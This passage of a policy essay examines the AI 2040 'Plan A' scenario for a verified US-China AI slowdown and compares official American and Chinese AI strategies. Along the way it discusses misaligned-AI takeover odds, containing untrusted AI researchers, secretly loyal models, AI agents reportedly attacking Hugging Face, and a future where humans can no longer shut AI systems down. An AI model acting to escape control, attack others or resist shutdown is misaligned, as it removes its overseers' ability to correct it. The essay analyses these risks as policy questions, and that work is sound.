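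Hardly anyone has looked for effects from these exercises, so the lack of evidence does not mean that they had none. Tracing a law to a workshop of 12 people would be difficult, but a smaller test is possible. Organisers could ask officials which AI policies they would fund, invite a random half to a workshop, send the other half only the reading, and ask everyone again six months later. Lempert and colleagues propose comparing workshops with and without history, which would help improve the method but would not show whether officials acted differently afterwards.

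Mont Fleur comes closest to having a demonstrated effect, possibly because of how it differed from the AI workshops. Its participants spent nine days together, did research between meetings and then presented their conclusions around the country for months, and several were about to enter government. But it is a single case, remembered because South Africa's transition succeeded. Similar exercises in countries where negotiations collapsed would be much harder to find.

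## What does a detailed positive plan look like, and does it hold up?

The AI workshops produced stories and lists of policies, but participants did not have to describe, year by year, how a government would get from the policies to the future in the story. The AI Futures Project attempted this in AI 2040: Plan A, published on 9 July 2026. The 90-page scenario runs from 2027 to 2040, and more than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification and economics. In its announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction, and the least bad plan it knows of.

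Six people wrote AI 2040. Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to Hamamoto's (2026) *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary that covers revisions up to early October. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group behind the plan, supplied many of the core ideas. The group's previous scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast, and according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

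### A wise America in a believable world

The scenario makes one large assumption, that the American government makes only good choices. Every other actor behaves naturally and tries to thwart the United States when it has a reason to. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten that the team therefore worked hard to explain why China would sign an agreement. In the scenario, Chinese leaders share American fears about social disruption and rogue AI. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement, and they worry about what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

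Kokotajlo calls this method "scenario scrutiny". In a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August 2026, he argues that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody writes down what carrying them out would involve. He takes the idea from military planning. Before the Battle of Midway, Japanese officers played a war game in which the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked theirs. They dismissed the result because they assumed that the Americans didn't know they were coming, and then lost the battle in much the same way. The story supports the method, but it also shows that planners can find a flaw and explain it away. Plan A has had an easier test than a war game, since the same people wrote both sides' moves. Kokotajlo hopes that policymakers will eventually play out Plan A against opponents who are trying to break it.

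The assumption about America limits what the scenario can test. A critic can fairly ask whether China would sign or whether inspectors would catch cheating, because the scenario is presented as realistic on those points. It isn't presented as realistic about Washington, where most ambitious policies first run into trouble.

### From the agreement to superintelligence

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if nobody intervened. Congress passes a weak transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both are trying to cheat. The agreement regulates chips because software can cross a border in seconds, while training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, and the most advanced ones come from a few factories.

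The first year's measures are crude. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors into the other's facilities. All new training stops, but companies can still serve customers with existing models. Inspectors fit equipment that shows nobody is secretly training new ones. Limiting the bandwidth between chips, for example, makes a data centre very inefficient for training. Auditors from both countries also watch the chip factories, which may sell only to licensed customers. Most other countries join by the end of the year.

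Training resumes in 2030, in data centres where companies must publish nearly everything they do, though customers' conversations stay private. Publication lets outsiders spot dangerous methods or a model trained to be secretly loyal to its maker, and it helps companies in other countries catch up. The United States and China set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. They try to get most of the improvement from adding chips rather than inventing better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

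The strangest part of the plan is how the data centres would be switched off. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's machines, so the owners would destroy them first. Each side would also hold a kill switch for the other's chips. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", and Kokotajlo describes it as a fail-safe that gives two frightened governments something to destroy without going to war.

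In the plan, AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and the two countries stop raising the ceiling on its capabilities. Very large numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Nobody yet knows how far to trust them, so the plan relies on containing them in the meantime. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster, could do it in a few years. If they fail, the two countries can continue the pause.

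Most people lose their jobs during these years. They live on a "citizen's dividend", which the government funds by charging for permits to own chips and robots. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes the permits as an international cap-and-trade system. The caps also keep countries from racing to outgrow each other. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years.

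In 2040 regulators start to lift the limits, and superintelligence follows. AI systems get the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, while human governments go on deciding policy. By then people could no longer shut the systems down if they wanted to. The plan therefore keeps its steps reversible for a decade so that humanity can take an irreversible one with more confidence. The 2030s are what MacAskill calls a waystation, but the plan already sets out what comes after them. Anyone who thinks humanity should never hand over that much control has reason to reject the plan even if every earlier step works.

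### Where the numbers come from

The scenario is full of precise figures, and they do not all deserve the same trust.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that each side could be hiding after a year | About 1% | Estimate from sales records, satellite images and inspections |
| Growth in real GDP in 2032 | About 50% | The authors' economic model |
| Citizen's dividend per American adult | $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million in 2035 | The same model, plus a political choice about who is paid |
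| Americans in work | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 | The same model |
| Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A | 72% | One author's judgement |
| Chance that governments adopt Plan A | 3–15% | Five authors' judgement |

Alexander says inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, while in the scenario itself each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The difference hardly matters, but even these small percentages represent many chips. Hamamoto reports that 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2029 equals about 2,800 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. The world total would then equal 280 million H100s. Inspectors never trace about 0.5 percent of it, or the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, which is 140 times the holding that a company must declare in the first round.

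One possible reply is that these chips matter less every year. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, and the missing 1.4 million are about 0.002 percent of that. This argument holds as long as computing power decides who is ahead. A secret project that found a much better algorithm could do damage out of proportion to its share of the chips.

Verification looks affordable. 80,000 Hours puts the cost at less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. The political difficulty depends on what inspectors have to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable approaches for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. Plan A needs limits on mobile robots as well as on fixed data centres.

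The boldest figures are for growth. 80,000 Hours gives growth of about 85 percent for 2032–33 instead of 50, and a reader of the announcement quotes a footnote saying that in the plan's model the world economy grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. At the usual American rate of 3 percent, an economy grows by about a third in a decade.

Kokotajlo reasons that if machines can do practically every job more cheaply than people, and factories can keep making more machines, the workforce could double every year instead of every few decades. This follows fairly well if the machines can do practically everything, including building the factories and power stations, but that is a big assumption. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whose criticism Hamamoto reports, doubts that a realistic scenario can include 50 percent growth in one year. He notes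 that even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country.

The dividend depends entirely on this growth. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1 million would cost $270 trillion a year, about nine times the size of the American economy today. An earlier version of the plan started the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and raised it to $1.6 million in 2035. The current figure for 2035 is more than a third lower, which suggests that it is very uncertain. The amounts are also a poor guide to living standards. In the plan, manufactured goods become very cheap and land becomes more expensive, so a person who receives $1 million in 2035 might own several robots and still be unable to afford a house near the sea.

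Reported employment figures also differ. The scenario's dashboard shows 17 percent of Americans working in 2038, 80,000 Hours reports 8 percent by 2036–37, and Pethokoukis objected to a figure of around 12 percent. Revisions to the scenario may explain the differences. Under any of the three figures, a government would need to prepare for most people losing their wages.

### Why not faster, and why not much slower?

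The scenario also sketches other paths the United States could take in 2029. Their labels come from Greenblatt (2025), whose author later helped write AI 2040. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2040, estimated how each path would go.

| Path | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
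| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down a little | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the individual figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. By his estimates, if humanity avoids takeover, the chance of a great future is about 58 percent under Plan A (42 divided by 72) and 40 percent under Plan D. Most of the advantage he sees in Plan A therefore comes from avoiding takeover. He thinks there is a large chance of a mediocre future even after a successful slowdown.

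The authors reject racing for three reasons. They expect developers to lose control of AI systems that improve themselves at nearly full speed. If a developer did keep control, a chief executive or president would have enough power to become a dictator. Other nuclear powers might foresee this and start a war to stop it. Plan C gains only a few months, which they consider far too little time for small safety teams. Plan B gains more time but risks war, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

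They also think a slowdown can last too long. Alexander mainly worries that the agreement will collapse before anyone has used the time well, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A treaty with a constant 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 57 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. If the yearly chance of collapse is 2 percent, those figures rise to 80 and 60 percent.

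The missing chips set a second limit, because by the plan's estimate a secret project could turn them into a decisive military advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Better technology sets a third. Inspectors can ignore home computers for now, since training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, according to the plan's estimate cited in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university laboratory can train a dangerous model, the agreement would need far more intrusive policing. Alexander adds that delay prolongs other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. These arguments point to a slowdown of a decade or two, though none singles out 2040.

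### Would an American government do this?

One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argues that the plan rests on an unstated assumption that politicians will think about AI as AI safety researchers do. Most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects, and foreign policy seldom follows a long-term strategy even when the main rival is obvious. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that American politics could produce a suitable president within the three or four years available. The commenter thinks it would take someone on the political right with firm support from his own side and some trust from the other.

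Saying that the plan assumes good choices on purpose is a weak defense. The agreement would have to survive at least two more presidential elections after the one that produced it. Once growth takes off, the plan relies on trustworthy AI advisers to help voters and politicians make better decisions, yet Kokotajlo himself warns that a slightly biased chatbot with 100 million users could swing an election. Publishing how companies train the advisers would help if outsiders could detect the bias.

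Timing is another difficulty. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he sees about an even chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028. In the scenario, the president does not propose the agreement until 2029. If his forecast is right, there is about an even chance that the plan as written would start after the process it is meant to prevent has begun.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events, which makes the plan more realistic. He told Lawfare he regrets that nothing important happens in the plan until China signs. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because many Americans want regulation whatever China does and a working domestic system would make an agreement with China easier to reach. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which borrow heavily from them. In August the group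 proposed several domestic measures, such as making companies reserve 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers, or letting them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The reader who doubted the politics thinks a president who wanted to control AI would be more likely to take over the companies than to agree to a treaty. The Defense Production Act already gives the president broad powers over private industry, AI companies are unpopular, and the candidate with the simplest solution may win. The reader also argues that it would be odd for a government to believe superintelligence is imminent and dangerous and still leave it in private hands.

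Plan B includes a takeover of this kind, in which the government merges the leading companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project under the president. Plan A has no such merger, but nothing in it would prevent one. Kokotajlo calls a group of companies in a single country "a monopoly waiting to happen", which is why he wants several countries to have frontier AI. That arrangement would protect other countries better than it would protect Americans. Inspectors could still check state-owned data centres, so a takeover need not end the slowdown, but it would undo much of the plan's effort to spread power within the United States.

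### Who gains power under Plan A?

Another objection in the same discussion is that the plan concentrates political power in order to control AI, which the Astral Codex Ten commenter compares to "unclogging the kitchen sink by burning your house down." The United States and China would jointly decide who may buy advanced chips and how capable AI may become, and Alexander admits that other countries would barely have a vote.

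Kokotajlo answers that power is already concentrating in American companies. Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them. Before the agreement, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent, though the 45 percent goes mainly to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip industries.

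Money is much less evenly spread. In 2032 an American adult receives $45,000, about 38 times the average of $1,200 for an adult in most other countries. In 2035 the American receives about $1 million and the foreigner $9,000, a ratio of about 111 to 1. Webull, an investment platform, reports that the payments abroad would go to about four billion adults and leave out China, which would have its own boom. The plan presents the foreign dividend as a concession to political reality rather than as fair. The government of Nigeria or Indonesia might still prefer this to receiving nothing from an American monopoly, but it would have little say in the plan.

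### If the agreement breaks down

Tom Davidson makes the most damaging criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back self-improving AI while the world builds far more chips. If the agreement then collapses, those chips make the resulting race much faster. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson reports Plan A's estimate that ten times more computing power would make AI improve itself about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times. The table applies both figures to a burst of self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030.

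| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length if each tenfold increase makes it 5 times faster | Length if each makes it 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 2 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day | 4–5 days |

Even on the lower guess, governments would have only days to react in 2040. Each would also be tempted to strike first, fearing that a rival already had.

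The plan calls for destroying the new chips as soon as somebody breaks the agreement. Davidson doubts that the victim would do it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back from striking for fear of retaliation, but here the same fear would stop a government from destroying the cheater's data centres when the plan requires it. Suppose the United States cheats. China can destroy the American machines and lose its own in return, or it can keep its own and join the race. Destruction would also leave China further behind, because both countries keep their older chips in reserve and the United States has far more of those. China's computing power would fall from a little over half that of the United States to a tenth.

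To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson observes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on its exports, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. This might make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy without anyone deciding to.

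Davidson's better suggestion is to limit chips first and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved too dangerous, but they would struggle to remove chips that everyone had come to depend on. But better algorithms can leak to secret projects, and the resulting systems may reason in ways that people cannot follow. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but his point about keeping options open seems right. The plan favours chips because an engineer can switch them off, but that doesn't make the decision to add them politically reversible.

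Davidson also worries that a collapse would leave China stronger than it is today, since it would have caught up on algorithms and probably on chip technology. He thinks this could end in a single global dictatorship. Even so, he is sympathetic to Plan A and expects it to reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases this danger. His criticism matters more if the present course is less dangerous. If racing is almost certain to end in disaster, a faster race later makes little difference, but if the risk is only 10 percent, Plan A could make things considerably worse.

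### Too fast for some and too slow for others

Many of the people who fear AI most would prefer Plan S, short for "shut it all down". Under Plan S, governments track the world's chips, ban research into better algorithms and stop frontier development indefinitely, but people can keep using existing systems. The authors think this might be better than their own plan, Plan A, because it is simpler and well-meaning regulators are less likely to get it wrong. They still recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, and by then researchers limited to weaker systems would have learned less about alignment.

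Davidson's criticism weakens this argument. An agreement that would collapse under Plan S might also collapse under Plan A, and the race that followed would start with many more chips. Plan A is the better choice only if the extra safety research is worth more than the time lost to a faster race. That depends largely on whether expert-level AI systems would do honest and useful alignment research, which nobody can know before building them.

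Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, object that delay means lost lives and wealth. Alexander replies that the slow path in Plan A is faster than the fast path most of them imagine. An economist hoping for 10 percent growth in the 2030s would get more than 100 percent, and someone hoping for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get it by 2035. But this reply works only for people who believe the growth model. For someone who thinks AI is a normal technology, the plan means accepting inspections, permits and a halt to training in exchange for benefits that may never come. Alexander concedes that if AI will only produce some useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. The ceiling would then do little harm, because AI would not reach it for a long time, but the halt and the permits would still be a heavy burden.

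### How likely do its authors think it is?

All five authors who gave estimates consider racing the most likely path. When the plan appeared, Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A at 15 percent and of Plan D at 30 percent. By the Lawfare interview, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he had moved to 18 and 20 percent. The rise for Plan A is too small to mean much, but he had become less convinced that companies would simply race. He was encouraged by an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, and he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter.

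Individual authors put the risk of a misaligned takeover at 19 to 30 percent even if Plan A is adopted. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of the risk under an earlier Plan A was 7 percent. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a figure of roughly 15 percent for total catastrophe, which is perhaps lower because he does not count every takeover as a total catastrophe. All of these are guesses, and the case for Plan A rests on the comparison with racing, where Lifland estimates the risk at 75 percent.

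Few people will read the whole scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects public debate to reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down, making a deal with China, monitoring computing power and being ready to destroy it. The blogger hardlyworking1 complains in *Executive summary* that the plan is inaccessible to all but the most committed readers. The plan gained a one-page summary for policymakers on 9 September.

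Kokotajlo asked for much less than Plan A in his Senate testimony, which he posted on 2 October. He wanted companies to reveal far more about their work and to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to something like 10 percent. Congress could require both without China's agreement. More openness would also help a government that later chose Plan S, or one that decided to let the companies race and wanted to track their progress.

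## What futures do the United States and China say they want?

Plan A calls for the American and Chinese governments to agree on a ceiling for AI. Both governments have already published accounts of what AI is for, and neither account includes a ceiling. The main American text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July. A month later, China's State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which tells provinces and ministries how to spread AI through the country by 2035. The programme is usually called AI Plus.

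Official texts are the best evidence of what each government wants, because officials can turn them into budgets and rules. Essays by company leaders are weaker evidence of a national aim, although the companies decide what to build. Opinion polls show what citizens hope for and fear, but they bind neither government.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is for | Discovery, prosperity and military strength, achieved by winning a race | Productivity, better services and "Chinese-style modernization" |
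| Who should benefit | Americans first, then allies who use American systems | Everyone in China, then developing countries |
| Role of the state | Remove rules, speed up construction, buy AI, restrict exports | Set targets, steer investment, use AI to govern |
| Place of AGI | Absent from the 2025 plan, but "super intelligence" has been the official term for all AI since September 2026 | No target for AGI |
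| Time horizon | Near-term actions with no end date | Targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| World order | An alliance that runs on American technology | Wider participation, through the United Nations and a new body in Shanghai |

### What AI is for, and by when

In its AI plan, the White House expects an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at once. It says Americans will discover new materials, make new drugs, harness energy in new ways and read ancient scrolls that nobody could read before. This description takes up about a page, and the rest of the plan consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. The plan gives no date for any of these benefits.

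According to the plan, winning the AI race will bring this golden age. But some benefits don't depend on who wins. If a Chinese laboratory found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, American patients could take it, and anyone can read a deciphered scroll. Winning matters more for the administration's other goals, such as military superiority and the power to set technical standards, where one country's gain is largely the other's loss. Separating these goals can help officials see which ones require the United States to beat China.

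The State Council's AI Plus plan calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage as an intelligent economy and smart society. This makes AI Plus roughly a backcast, with a goal for 2035 and milestones on the way.

The milestones are less demanding than they look, because the State Council does not define the penetration rate. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, people could meet the target by replacing their old phones. Suppose nobody has such a phone today, everyone replaces their phone every three years, and every new phone includes an assistant. Penetration would reach 67 percent after two years and 100 percent after three, whether or not anyone found the assistant useful. A stricter definition would still measure how widespread AI is, which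 is only loosely related to how well people live.

AI Plus is better at describing ordinary life, with farm drones, virtual teachers, health assistants that everyone can use, and AI companions for elderly people. Ministries can act on a list like that. The Communist Party's leaders endorsed the programme in October 2025, in their proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, and urged the country to lead in applying AI in industry. A follow-up document on manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, requires officials to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for the rest.

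Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, two Americans outside the government, tried to define what winning should mean in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Kritik Bakis republished. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman is a law student who has built AI systems for the government. To them, success means that AI makes the United States and its allies safer and more democratic, with prosperity that most people share. They also want AI to help with global problems such as public health, and to extend American advantages over China.

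This is a better aim than dominance, because prosperity and democracy are worth having whatever China does. Officials would still face hard choices. For example, sharing a powerful medical AI system with Chinese hospitals would improve public health but might give up an advantage over China, and the definition doesn't specify which matters more.

Sullivan and Feldman then describe eight possible worlds, based on whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The essay mentions a "positive vision" only once, in World Six, where AI hits limits, copying is hard and China is not racing. Washington would then have a comfortable lead and room to work out what it wants the world to look like. This seems backwards. A government in a close race has even more need to know what it would do with a victory, because it has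 to decide which risks to take to win.

### Workers and the state

Both governments promise that AI will help workers while preparing for it to replace some of them. In its AI plan, the White House predicts that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. But it also directs the Department of Labor to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and to set up a research hub to plan for a range of possible effects on employment.

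The State Council wants to put AI agents into jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and to steer innovation towards areas that create many jobs. This goes further than retraining, because it tries to influence which kinds of AI are developed. A city could, for example, subsidise robots that inspect mines and give nothing to a company that automates call centres. This may be hard to do, because the State Council also wants AI in every stage of industrial production and in services from finance to law, where many firms will adopt it to save on staff costs.

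Neither government has proposed anything like the citizen's dividend in Plan A. The State Council wants everyone to share in the benefits, and the White House expects living standards to rise for all Americans, but both seem to rely on people having jobs. Relying on jobs is reasonable if AI makes workers more productive, since wages would spread much of the gain. But if AI replaces most workers, as AI company leaders sometimes predict, many people could end up with less even if national income rises.

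The American plan is partly deregulatory. It directs agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. The administration later went further with a draft legislative agenda that would override state AI laws without creating any new regulator. The agenda, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), had not been enacted by July 2026.

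But the plan also gives the federal government a lot to do. It opens public land to data centres, tightens export controls on chips and gives federal employees access to frontier models. Developers can build nearly anything, but agencies may only hire those whose systems officials accept as politically "objective". The Commerce Department must also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

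The government has since become more involved with frontier AI, though without much legal force. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations complained that the framework was confidential and urged President Trump to publish it. Their complaint is fair, because voters cannot judge whether the review serves them without being able to read its rules.

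On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

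IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage in which the signatories say they want "a positive future for the American people and the world". The rest of the passage is about controls. If the companies kept all their promises, the public could be more confident that AI systems were doing what their developers intended, but it would still not know what the developers, or the president, intended them to do.

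The state has a larger part in China's vision. AI Plus directs public investment towards AI, including "patient capital" that can go years without a return, and promises to tolerate failed experiments. It also makes government one of the main users of AI. Officials are to use it to plan cities, inspect workplaces, warn of disasters, manage public security and identify information online. Some of these uses, such as earlier flood warnings, would be welcome almost anywhere, but the cameras and data that make those warnings possible could also help the police find out who attended a protest.

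### The world each government wants to lead

The White House wants to export American chips, models and applications to every country willing to join its "AI alliance", so that allies do not become dependent on Chinese systems. When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said he wanted the world to keep running on American technology.

American officials present this as respect for other countries' independence. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a speech in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty". A country gains some independence if it can run a powerful model in its own data centre. But under the Action Plan, officials would also explore chips that report their location and press allies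 to copy American export controls. A government whose hospitals depend on American chips would find it riskier to defy Washington on trade.

China describes AI as an international public good. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in Shanghai three days after the American plan, calls for shared infrastructure, open-source technology, common standards and help for poorer countries. At the conference where the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

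Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, founded WAICO in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He told the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

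In China's proposal, AI Plus names the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), and its founders make up about 15 percent of the UN's 193 members. The help China offers is also modest so far. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is about eight per country per year if roughly 130 countries share them equally.

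Indonesia or Brazil could reasonably accept parts of both offers, sending engineers to train in China and buying American chips. But neither a seat on WAICO's council nor membership of the American alliance would give either country much say over the advanced models that companies in Hangzhou or San Francisco train. The two official visions are more alike in this respect than their language suggests, although China's at least includes an organisation where poorer countries can raise the issue.

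### What American company leaders promise

Company leaders have written much more vividly about the future than either government. The fullest account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies. He compares this to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

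Amodei predicts that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Doctors might then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hopes for much faster growth in poor countries but is less sure of it, because corruption and weak institutions may be harder for AI to overcome than disease.

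Amodei's prediction about medicine is bold. It implies progress at about ten times the normal speed, though he doesn't expect a thousand times because cells take time to grow, trials need patients, and laws and habits change slowly. A drug that prevents dementia in people who start taking it at 50 may need many years of testing, no matter how quickly an AI system designs it. In its plan, the White House similarly warns that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run many more experiments.

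In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away (3,000 days is a little over eight years). He expected people eventually to fix the climate and discover all of physics. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant in the 2030s. These dates are not unusual in the industry. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if progress continues as many leaders of frontier laboratories believe it will.

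A serious objection to promises of cures and cheap energy is that they leave out the hard questions. Almost everyone wants to cure cancer, but people disagree about who will pay for the cure, who will own the AI systems that found it, and how much risk is worth taking to get it sooner. If AI discovered a treatment for dementia and its owner charged $50,000 a year per patient, treating five million patients would cost $250 billion a year. A government would then have to raise taxes, force down the price or let many patients go without.

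Energy raises a similar problem. The White House expects AI to help Americans find new ways of producing energy, but it warns in the same plan that AI requires far more electricity and that American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. The demand is arriving before any discovery that would meet it. Households could therefore pay more for power for years, and somebody has to decide whether they or the data centres should pay for it.

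The objection is partly unfair to both authors. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a fund financed by an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and private land. He estimated that it could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. This answers the question of who benefits, though the amount is far below the $45,000 with which Plan A begins. By 2025 he had become vaguer. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and expected the world to get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies that had never been possible before.

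Amodei is unusually open about wanting a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. Beijing would presumably see this as an ultimatum. Amodei hopes that China's leaders would eventually prefer joining the coalition to losing to it, but he admits that this outcome is not guaranteed.

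These are the hopes of people who sell AI, which is one reason not to mistake them for national policy. Another is that, as Sullivan and Feldman observe, many American laboratories are betting on superintelligence and spending heavily on enormous training runs, when the country might gain more from safe and widespread use. Some of the companies would also like to train abroad, where energy is cheaper, rules are looser and more capital is available.

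### Is America racing to AGI while China spreads AI?

In a common account of the rivalry, the United States is racing to build AGI while China concentrates on diffusion, the spread of AI through ordinary firms, services and public bodies. Some good evidence supports this account. China's AI Plus sets targets for adoption but none for AGI, and a commentator in the South China Morning Post noted that it "stops short" of pursuing AGI. On the American side, an interviewer for the Council on Foreign Relations described AGI as the objective that gets the most attention. At the signing of the September accord, Trump said that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and that there would probably be no second place.

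His words are hard to interpret, however, because on the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. As Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out, the industry normally reserves the term for AI that surpasses humans, and the new usage stretches it to cover today's systems. Winning super intelligence could therefore equally mean building AI that surpasses humans or selling more chips and chatbots than China does.

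The 2025 plan does not fit the account well. In it, the White House argues that AI is held back by slow adoption, particularly by large organisations and in fields such as health care, and not necessarily by a lack of good models or applications. Its remedies resemble China's. American agencies are to encourage a "try-first" culture and set up places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, while Chinese officials set up pilot sites and allow for trial and error. Both governments want AI in schools, factories and their own offices.

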